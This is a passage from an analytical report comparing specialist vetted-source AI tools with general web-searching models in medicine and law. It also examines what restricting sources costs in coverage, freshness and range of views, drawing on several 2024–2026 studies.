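Doctors usually choose between products, such as a specialist tool that answers from medical literature and a general model that can search the web. Two studies that compared such products in June 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Lawyers have a similar choice. In the main recent comparison, specialist legal tools had better sources than ChatGPT but were no more accurate.

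The medical dispute is about OpenEvidence, which is free for verified US clinicians, and UpToDate Expert AI, which costs an individual about $699 a year. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes both as drawing only from clinical sources. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the companies haven't published the tools' architectures, underlying models or training methods. Outsiders therefore can't check how strictly the tools keep to those sources.

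### A win for the general models

Vishwanath and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared the two tools with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The team, from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, used three tests:

- 500 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
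- 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, which scores answers against criteria that physicians wrote.
- 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's own secure version of GPT during routine care.

Twelve physicians rated the answers to the real queries from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Each answer went to three of the physicians, who did not know which system had produced it. The comparison also included Google's AI Overview search summaries.

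| System | Exam questions | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1–4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models won all three tests, but on the exam Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. The exam is also becoming too easy to be of much use. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a newer OpenEvidence model, Darwin, scored 100% on MedQA.

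The physicians' ratings are better evidence. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the specialist tools, which did about as well as Google's free summary. But the systems didn't differ significantly in how often they hallucinated or gave harmful advice. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, averaging 2.84, and Vishwanath and colleagues suggest its weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

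The physicians' notes on low-scoring answers suggest OpenEvidence also left out important information. The team sorted the notes into categories and counted 52 problems with OpenEvidence's answers. Fifteen were incomplete clinical content, 13 were disorganised text, and 12 were omissions that mattered for safety. Only four were factual errors, compared with three each for GPT and Claude and one for Gemini. The counts are rough because the notes were optional and the team chose the categories afterwards.

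UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the real queries, while OpenEvidence and the general models declined 1–3%. These refusals could explain much of UpToDate's low average score. If the physicians gave every refusal the minimum score of 1, UpToDate's answers to the remaining queries averaged about 3.7, roughly level with Gemini's. A tool limited to a fixed library should decline when the library has no answer, but a doctor who needs an answer may reasonably prefer a tool that gives one.

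### Objections to the study

The paper changed a lot during peer review. An earlier version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025), tested older general models and used only the exam and HealthBench. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was the only judge, and that another OpenAI model had come first. Both reviewers worried that the general models had been trained on the public questions.

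The team replaced the single judge with a panel of GPT, Gemini and Claude, and added the 100 real queries, which had never been public. The reviewer thought this was an improvement but pointed out that the models on the panel were still among those being evaluated. The team agreed that readers should treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as a supplement.

One remaining objection is that the researchers used the specialist tools through their websites, which may add hidden instructions or cut answers short, but reached the general models through APIs, which are connections for software. The researchers replied that the specialist tools had no public API. They also declined to make all the answers the same length and format, because they considered layout and length part of what a doctor gets from a product. That's reasonable for someone choosing a product, but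 it makes the scores a poor guide to the quality of the underlying sources.

The team also didn't check the quality of the citations, which they acknowledged as a limitation. The omission is serious because the specialist tools' main attraction is their sources.

For the exam and HealthBench, the team collected OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025 and UpToDate's in November, but didn't run the general models until February 2026. The general models had already won in the earlier version, so the delay doesn't explain their lead, though it may have widened it. For the real queries, the team ran every system in February.

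Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati responded in *Nature Medicine* with "Limited benchmarks constrain the conclusions of a general-purpose versus clinical AI comparison". *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the response as questioning the study's conclusion because the tests were limited in scope. This is a strong objection to the exam and HealthBench results. The 100 real queries are closer to medical practice, but they are a small sample from one health system. One of the peer reviewers also mentioned NOHARM, a test of the safety of medical advice, on which a specialist model narrowly beat the best general one.

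OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging "irredeemable methodological flaws" and an undisclosed conflict of interest, Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. The company claims that the researchers asked for access to its API for a competing product and published the paper after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. A conflict of interest could have influenced which tests the team chose, but it's harder to see how it could have swayed physicians who didn't know which system they were rating.

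UpToDate complained that the study's sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the study. The researchers had published their scoring guide and some example queries, but not the full set.

### A win for OpenEvidence

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that US physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. A model first lightly reworded the questions to remove identifying details.

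In total, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. The answers had identical formatting, and the physicians didn't know which systems had written them. For each pair, they chose the better answer on five dimensions or called it a tie.

The main measure was the win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and GPT-5.5 more accurate in 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 points. The table shows each system's average against the other three, in percentage points:

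| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence's 24.7 points for accuracy reflect physicians' preferences rather than a count of correct answers, since there was no answer key. Those preferences were often mild, and counting only the answers rated "much better" reduces the figure to 9.6 points. The physicians also took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on all five dimensions. A specialist could spot a bad recommendation in that time but could hardly check the evidence behind both answers.

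The 38.8 points for source quality are even harder to interpret, because the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations and had to judge the sources from whatever the text mentioned or from a general impression. In a separate group that saw the citations, OpenEvidence's win difference for source quality was higher, at 59.3 points. This is fairly good evidence that physicians found its sources more authoritative, although some may have recognised its citation style. The ratings don't establish that the cited papers supported the claims.

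The company helped plan the study's data collection, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who completed it. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted did so, and they may not be typical. But the researchers had no affiliation with the company, specified their analysis in advance and released the questions, answers and ratings. Familiarity may have helped OpenEvidence. Its win difference for accuracy was 33.8 points among physicians registered with it, but it was still 22.6 points among the others.

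### Why the results differ

Each study took its real queries from users of a tool it was testing. The NYU clinicians had chosen to ask a version of GPT, and the physicians in the other study had chosen OpenEvidence. Adam Rodman, a physician who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple things like a drug dose, but asks a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other doctors do the same, each set of queries probably favoured the kind of tool it came from.

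The source of the queries can't fully explain the studies' different results, because both studies also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, AI judges applying fixed criteria scored GPT-5.2 far above OpenEvidence. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy and 27.6 for source quality. The studies used different selections of questions and different model versions. Even so, either the grading method made a large difference, OpenEvidence had improved a lot in nine months, or both.

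AI judges may not be the only reason the grading differed. Feng and colleagues also had the three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, even though their own answers were being compared with it. They disagreed with the physicians about the rest of the ranking, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The fixed criteria in HealthBench may therefore matter more than who applies them. A checklist gives an answer credit for each expected point it mentions, while a specialist comparing two answers can decide that one important recommendation outweighs several minor ones.

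The human graders had different tasks too. The 12 physicians in the NYU study rated each answer separately, and Feng and colleagues note that the physicians were not known to have been matched to questions by specialty. A cardiologist is more likely than a general physician to notice slightly wrong advice about a heart drug, and a non-specialist may give more weight to how clearly the answer reads. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that its rating method would favour general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

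Presentation may also have hurt OpenEvidence in the NYU study. Feng and colleagues obtained its answers through an API because copying them from the website can damage the formatting or cut them short. Copying errors could explain some of the disorganised text that bothered the NYU physicians, although OpenEvidence's own writing may equally have been the cause.

In the second study, style may have hurt GPT-5.5 instead. Its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and all four systems had a positive win difference for accuracy when their answers were longer. But length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's success, because its win difference for accuracy was still 17.2 points when its answer was shorter.

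Web access doesn't explain the disagreement either, because both teams turned on web search for the general models. But a model with search available doesn't necessarily use it for every question, and one that answers from memory will have fewer sources to show a doctor.

### A third comparison

The best system can depend on the task even when one team writes all the questions. Zhao and colleagues tested ten systems, including OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence came seventh, with 36.3% of the available points, on 852 short cases that stated the clinical question. It came first, with 44.7%, on 365 cases that supplied a full laboratory report and left the system to work out what was wrong.

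The study used Chinese questions and mostly Chinese guidelines, so an answer based on an equally good international guideline could lose points. The team also queried OpenEvidence through its website but most of the other systems through APIs. Zhao and colleagues say their results don't resolve the dispute.

All ten systems correctly answered at least 97.5% of 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines, but they did much worse on the patient cases. Their main difficulty was evidently applying the recommendations to a particular patient, and a vetted library doesn't automatically help with that.

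The systems also rarely cited the guideline that justified a conclusion. On the laboratory cases, they earned an average of 16.5% of the points for stating the relevant rule and naming a source, compared with 36.6% for applying such rules to the patient. A system could therefore reach the right conclusion without showing where it came from. The instructions didn't ask for sources, which makes the low score less surprising, but doctors still need them to check an answer.

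### Products differ in more than their sources

None of these studies isolates the effect of vetted literature. OpenEvidence and Gemini differ in their sources, but also in their underlying models, training, search components, instructions and layout. Suppose vetted literature adds eight points to any model's score, and a specialist tool's underlying model scores ten points lower than its rival's. The tool would lose by two points even though its sources had helped. A tool could also win because its developers had tailored its answers to what doctors like, even if the literature added nothing.

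*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most of the medically trained models it tested didn't outperform several general models. But the systems also differed in generation, scale and overall capability, so the result isn't evidence that medical training is ineffective.

A cleaner test would compare the same model using OpenEvidence's library and using the open web. The neurology study of Perplexity's models made that kind of comparison with a different vetted source and found a benefit, although OpenEvidence scored below the two better-scoring restricted models. This suggests that a vetted source can improve a model's performance, but that not every product built on vetted sources will outperform its competitors.

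### Legal research tools

Legal publishers have collected court decisions for well over a century, and their editors mark the ones that later courts have overruled. An AI tool built on such a database should have a large advantage over a general model. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested this by putting about 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4 without a search tool. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it.

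Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to about 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but most of its answers were incomplete. GPT-4 hallucinated most often, on 43% of the questions, but it was accurate about half the time, more often than Westlaw's tool.

Some of the errors involved genuine legal sources. Lexis+ AI presented the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. Like the 2008 Ambien label, the decision was authentic but out of date. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a question's false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, when she had joined it.

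That study is now mainly of historical interest, because all the tools have changed and general models can now usually search. A randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, published in early 2025, tested somewhat newer tools. Law students completed legal tasks without AI, with Vincent AI, a specialist tool that looks up legal sources, or with OpenAI's o1-preview, a general reasoning model. o1-preview improved the depth of the students' analysis but introduced some hallucinations. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI. Looking up legal sources may explain the difference between the tools, but they also used different models.

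In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a more direct comparison. It gave about 200 US legal research questions to three specialist legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and to a general model, ChatGPT with web search. It scored each answer for accuracy and, separately, for authoritativeness, meaning how well the answer was supported by suitable and valid legal sources.

ChatGPT and the legal tools were all roughly 80% accurate, but on authoritativeness the legal tools averaged about 76% and ChatGPT about 70%. The specialist tools' advantage was therefore in their sources. This matters to a lawyer, who has to cite a decision that a court will accept. If a correct answer is supported only by a law firm's blog, the lawyer still has to find the decision.

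The report doesn't show how much a legal database adds, because the specialist tools and ChatGPT may have used different models. It also didn't include Lexis or Westlaw, which have the largest collections of vetted legal material.

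## What does restriction cost in coverage, freshness and range of views?

A chatbot confined to vetted sources will decline some questions that it could have answered using the open web. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Nobody can settle that in general, but simple arithmetic shows how harmful wrong answers must be for the restriction to do more good than harm.

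### When declining is worth it

The penalty scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks works here too, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −c for a wrong one. Suppose that, over the same questions, the open web gives R more right answers than the vetted collection and also W more wrong ones. The vetted collection scores higher when

c > R / W

In the Icelandic evaluation, the curated articles addressed the question 48.5% of the time, with 89% of those answers accurate, and the open web 91.5% of the time, with 85% accurate. If an answer that missed the question counts as declining, the scores are:

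| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curated articles | 43.2 | 5.3 | 51.5 | 43.2 − 5.3c |
| Open web | 77.8 | 13.7 | 8.5 | 77.8 − 13.7c |

Using the web gave 34.6 more right answers and 8.4 more wrong ones, so the curated articles score higher only if c, the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one, is greater than about 4.1. A public service might well decide that one false statement during a referendum campaign does more harm than four correct answers do good. For routine questions about how the EU works, that weighting seems too strict.

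The threshold is very uncertain because the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. If the curated and web answers were both really 87% accurate, the threshold would rise to about 6.7. If the curated answers were 92% accurate and the web answers 82%, it would fall to about 2.4.

The Japanese cancer study gives a very different result. With GPT-4, the vetted chatbot and the Google chatbot each gave 22 answers without hallucinations, but the Google chatbot also gave eight with hallucinations. R is therefore zero, and the vetted chatbot wins at any c above zero. With GPT-3.5, the Google chatbot added eight good answers and 12 bad ones, so the vetted chatbot wins if c is greater than about 0.67. Hardly anyone would put c below 1 for questions about cancer, since that would mean a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good.

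The results differ partly because the web's extra answers were mostly right in Iceland. In Japan, GPT-4 with Google gained ten good answers on questions that the vetted site didn't cover, but lost ten on the 31 questions that the site did cover, mainly because it declined to answer 17 of them. The Icelandic test also used a much newer model and a collection that nobody had updated since 2013.

Both calculations are illustrations, and neither gives a value of c that another institution could adopt. Nishisako and colleagues deliberately included questions that the vetted site didn't cover, and these made up half of the total, so the study doesn't show how often real patients would get no answer. Some of the answers without hallucinations were also too vague to count as correct.

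Scoring every refusal as zero is also a simplification. Some of the Japanese chatbots' refusals suggested contacting a cancer support centre, which is of some use to a patient. But a refusal may do harm if the patient then asks a chatbot with no sources instead.

An institution can also search its vetted collection first and use the web only when that fails. Einarsson and colleagues had reviews of both the curated and web versions for 179 questions. The web version alone answered 82 of them, and the curated version alone answered eight. Reviewers also noticed that some web answers missed a better article in the service's own archive. A combined service would recover most of the lost coverage, but the institution could no longer promise that every answer came from vetted material, so it would have to tell readers which ones did.

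### What publishers have closed

The coverage of training data depends on publishers as well as developers. A website can use a file called robots.txt, a convention that dates from the mid-1990s, to state which automated programs may copy its pages, though obeying the file is voluntary. For example, a newspaper can allow Google's search crawler but bar GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI.

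In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains used in three public training sets. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt completely barred at least one of the main AI or archive crawlers. The restricted share of tokens in the three sets rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. News sites accounted for much of the increase, and nearly 45% of the tokens from news sites in this group were restricted.

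A site can bar some developers and not others. Among the largest sources in one of the sets, sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.1% for Meta. The audit suggests that some of this is oversight, because site owners have to list each crawler by name and may not know them all. For example, 4.5% of sites barred crawler names that Anthropic doesn't recognise but not the crawler it uses.

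Many more sites set restrictions in their terms of service. Those restrictions covered 45–55% of tokens, although most crawlers don't read them. The terms often contradict the same site's robots.txt, so a developer who wants to respect a publisher's wishes may not be able to tell what they are. IPTC now recommends thirteen techniques for opting out, according to its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

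Some opt-outs may not be deliberate. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examines how far the default settings of hosting platforms determine the files that sites use to opt out. It also cites a 2025 finding that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully block GPTBot.

The figures for news are much higher. According to Search Engine Journal, the company BuzzStream analyzed 100 leading US and British news sites and found that 79% blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked at least one crawler that fetches pages to answer a user's question. An institution could therefore put a respected newspaper on its allowlist and find that its search tool can't open the newspaper's pages.

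Misinformation sites are far less likely than reputable news sites to bar AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites, and popularity alone didn't explain the gap. The share of reputable sites barring at least one had been 23% in September 2023.

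The gap was smaller when the team tested whether sites actually blocked crawlers. When they requested each home page while posing as Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. When they used another name associated with Anthropic, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The imbalance is therefore greatest for crawlers that obey robots.txt, which puts developers who behave well at a disadvantage.

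Provenance control could correct the imbalance by excluding the misinformation sites, but it wouldn't bring back the reputable ones. Many of the best sources have opted out, which leaves fewer for a developer who wants only respected sources and honours opt-outs. A rich company can pay for licences, but a university or a small public service probably can't afford them.

### What models lose by honouring opt-outs

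Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the loss directly. From FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web pages, they removed every document from sites that barred AI crawlers as of January 2025, which reduced the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the full collection and one on the reduced collection, using 100 billion tokens for each.

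The two models did about equally well on general knowledge. Over ten standard tests, the model with the full collection averaged 42.5% and the one that honoured opt-outs averaged 42.8%. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well, as if the whole industry had opted out, still gave an average of 42.6%.

These tests may be too hard to reveal a loss in such small models. Both models scored 32.0% on MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Apertus, the much larger Swiss model, was also trained without sites that had opted out, but it had no counterpart trained with those sites included.

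More specialised tests did show some losses. The model trained without opted-out sites was worse at facts from tables and lists, and at resisting claims altered to mislead. The team also continued training a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens, with and without the excluded medical sites. Including them raised its score on questions from biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. The same addition made no consistent difference to a model at a much earlier stage of training. The loss from opt-outs might therefore grow as models train for longer, though two models are too few to establish that.

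Fan and colleagues think that general knowledge held up partly because other sites republish the same material. Removing the excluded sites reduced the share of documents with a 50-word run in common with the *New York Times* only from 0.354% to 0.267%, so the model could still learn much of the newspaper's reporting from copies.

That helps developers who only want to honour opt-outs, but not those who want provenance control. A strict check on origins would also remove copies on unknown sites, because their authenticity is harder to establish than the original's. Strict provenance control could therefore lose considerably more knowledge than this experiment suggests.

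Opt-outs can also leave a collection out of date. Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt on each visit, so if a newspaper blocks the crawler, the archive keeps the articles it already has but gains no new ones. A developer who uses the archive without removing the older articles would have the newspaper's coverage of 2019 but not of 2026. Longpre and colleagues expected the restrictions to bias training data towards older content for similar reasons.

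### How fast vetted facts expire

A vetted collection also ages if nobody maintains it. Suppose each fact in it has the same constant chance of changing, at a rate of r per year, and that facts change independently of one another. The probability that a fact has stayed the same for t years is exp(−rt), so the share of the collection that is out of date after t years is

1 − exp(−rt)

The Icelandic articles were about 13 years old as the referendum approached. If 5% of such facts change each year, rt is 0.65 and about 48% of them would be out of date. At the same rate, a collection that editors fully refresh every year would be about 2.5% out of date on average, rising to about 5% just before each refresh.

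The rate of 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed rate of change | 13 years old | Just before a yearly refresh | Average with a yearly refresh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% a year | 12% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% a year | 48% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 20% a year | 93% | 18% | 9% |
| 100% a year | Nearly 100% | 63% | 37% |

The last row describes facts that change about once a year on average, such as a government department's latest annual budget. A yearly refresh is far too slow for those, though it would be more than adequate for the history of the EU's treaties.

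The formula overstates how much of an old collection is out of date, because real collections mix durable facts with short-lived ones. If half the facts never change and the other half change at 10% a year, the average starting rate is still 5%, but only 36% would be out of date after 13 years. The formula may also understate how many of the answers people receive are out of date, because people probably ask more often about matters that have recently changed.

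Reviewers flagged an outdated article in 6% of the curated Icelandic answers. This may understate how much of the archive was out of date, because the model often declined questions about current events and reviewers could easily miss an old figure that still looked plausible. The archive's age seems to have reduced coverage more than it caused visible errors.

The danger is greater when an old document answers the question directly, as in the medical tests where an outdated BMJ entry was worse than no entry. So an institution that can't keep its collection up to date would do better to remove documents on fast-changing subjects and let the chatbot decline to answer questions about them.

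### Does open search keep up with the news?

The open web should have its clearest advantage on recent events. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots with web search over 14 days in February 2026. They generated the questions each day from that day's BBC News reports in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish.

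| Chatbot | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

These scores are impressive for events that the BBC had reported only hours earlier. Newer models have since replaced all six. When the researchers turned search off for the questions from the US and Canada, accuracy fell by 31–46 percentage points. The chatbots still answered 51–61% correctly, partly by guessing among five options. A chatbot with a closed collection would be about as accurate on the day's news until an editor added it.

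But the multiple-choice format made the task easier. On one day in April, the team asked the same questions with and without the answer options. Removing the options lowered accuracy from 86.9% to about 70–71%, so a user who types an ordinary question about today's news should expect many more errors than the table shows.

Three AI judges classified all 1,497 errors and attributed only 1.8% to outdated information or confusion about dates, though the researchers think this is an undercount. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot hadn't found adequate material, and in 32.7% it had used a source on the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi report said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources said 10–12%. A chatbot that accurately reported the English figure was marked wrong.

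The BBC bars AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its work, which probably affected the results. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. The researchers suggest that Grok's developer may be less strict about observing such restrictions. Claude still got 90% of the questions right, so other sites evidently carried most of the same facts.

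A chatbot with access to the whole web can be as out of date as a closed archive if it answers from memory instead of searching. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a test by *Wired* after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Some of the AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers, including one that began "That didn't happen".

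### Who chooses the sources?

Every list of approved sources reflects somebody's judgement, which may be hard for users to see. In the Icelandic experiment, the trusted domains came from esbvaktin.is, a fact-checking project that a doctoral student built with help from AI. Einarsson and colleagues chose it because it was independent and documented its classifications. The chatbot cited the project's site 84 times, more than any other site, and reviewers flagged about 10% of those citations.

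The team also examined the politics of the news outlets that the service cited in its web answers, using a national survey to compare each outlet's readers with the Icelandic population. It measured political lean as the share of people on the right minus the share on the left. The average citation went to an outlet whose readers leaned 17 percentage points further right than the population. This slant did not appear in the separate experiment with the source list, where the average audience matched the population almost exactly, whether or not the prompt included the list.

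Removing the sources that reviewers distrusted could have introduced its own slant. Only two of the cited outlets had audiences that leaned nationalist, and both were alternative outlets that reviewers flagged. Outlets whose readers leaned internationalist received few or no flags. An allowlist based on those judgements would have excluded the outlets closest to many opponents of EU membership, just before a vote on whether to resume membership talks.

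That doesn't prove the reviewers were biased. The survey's respondents also rated the heavily flagged outlets as less politically independent, and an audience's politics isn't evidence about the accuracy of any particular article. But Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people might see the reviewers, who were specialists in European affairs, as pro-EU. A public service that excluded those outlets would need to show that it had applied the same standards to every outlet.

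Checking sources one at a time can also miss a one-sided answer. Suppose five reputable economists have written in favour of EU membership and five against. An answer that cites only the first five would pass every check on its sources while leaving out the case against membership.

### Rating organisations

A developer can take its list from an outside organisation instead. NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether they correct their errors and disclose who owns them. A site's owner can challenge its score on specific criteria, but the ratings have still led to political disputes. In 2023 Consortium News, a left-wing site that criticises US foreign policy, sued NewsGuard over its rating. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who soon afterwards became chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, accused technology companies of taking part in a "censorship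 cartel" and singled out NewsGuard. NewsGuard says that it applies the same apolitical criteria to every site and that many conservative outlets score well.

If a developer used NewsGuard's ratings to choose sources and its chatbot tests to measure the improvement, one organisation's judgement would determine both which sources the model used and how its answers were scored. The medical studies that took their questions from the vetted guideline had a similar weakness.

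The Journalism Trust Initiative, launched by Reporters Without Borders, focuses on how an outlet works. Outlets disclose information such as who owns them and how they correct mistakes, and an independent auditor can certify the outlet. This resembles the archivists' idea of record reliability. Such a scheme is harder to accuse of favouring particular opinions, but a certified newspaper can still print a false story. Small outlets may also lack the time or money for an audit, even if their reporting is good.

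Publishers' own decisions can narrow the range of views before anyone rates the sources. Among the 50 biggest news sites in a BuzzStream analysis reported by Press Gazette, those that blocked every AI crawler studied included the BBC, the *New York Times*, AP and the *Daily Mail*. Those that allowed all of them included Fox News, GB News, *The Independent* and Politico. A model whose crawlers obeyed these blocks would get an odd selection of the press, though the division isn't simply between left and right. Licensing can distort the selection further. Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, which found no BBC reporting in ChatGPT's answers about UK news and attributed the disparity to licensing agreements.

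### Smaller languages

The loss of coverage is probably worst in languages with few reliable sources. Icelandic has only about 370,000 speakers, so a list that excludes a handful of outlets may exclude a large part of the national debate. International ratings don't necessarily help. Media Bias/Fact Check, for example, concentrates on English-language sources, so a developer who admitted only sites it rated well would leave out many outlets just because it hadn't assessed them.

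Open search has the same problem in a less obvious form. In the BBC experiment, the chatbots answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89–91% for the other languages. For the Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any other source, including Hindi news outlets. The researchers attribute the gap more to search than to the models' command of Hindi. Part of the gap arose because the Hindi set included more local stories, and the team sent all of its queries from the United States, which may have favoured English results.

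Curation could improve this. An editor who reads Hindi could require the search tool to look at good Hindi outlets first, which would make the chatbot less likely to replace a local figure with an international one. But curation could also make matters worse if the editor admitted only sources with a worldwide reputation, because most of those publish in English.

### The case for choosing, and letting users choose

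The best argument for curation is that somebody always selects the sources. A search engine ranks pages by rules its users can't inspect, and the Icelandic service never cited the country's public broadcaster even though nobody had decided to exclude it. An institution that publishes its list can at least explain each choice and correct a bad one. It can also take responsibility for its answers more fully than it could if the sources changed from week to week.

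However, an approved list gives its editors power over which arguments people hear, which Einarsson and colleagues consider an uncomfortable position for a public body. Editors can also repeat the mistakes of the experts they trust, as they would have done with zolpidem dosing in 2008. A patient's report of feeling unfit to drive the morning after taking the drug is poor evidence about the right dose, but such reports can be the first sign that official advice needs to change.

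The harm from restricting sources depends on the subject. A source list for drug doses needs current official labels, and there is little room for legitimate disagreement about what they say. A list for questions about joining the EU has to include people who disagree about values as well as facts, and a rule that admits only government departments and universities would probably leave some of them out.

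Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting users decide, before they ask, which sites or kinds of source a chatbot may use. They note that few mainstream systems offer this, although NotebookLM, which uses uploaded documents, comes close. A doctor could choose her own country's guidelines, and a voter could get answers to the same question from official sources and then from campaigners on each side. The institution would still choose the default, which most people would presumably leave unchanged.

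Letting people choose a chatbot's sources also helps them avoid views they dislike. Someone who trusts only one partisan website could restrict the chatbot to it and get fluent answers that repeat its errors. Showing which sources the setting excludes might reduce that risk, but the Icelandic team hasn't tested whether such controls change what people check or believe.
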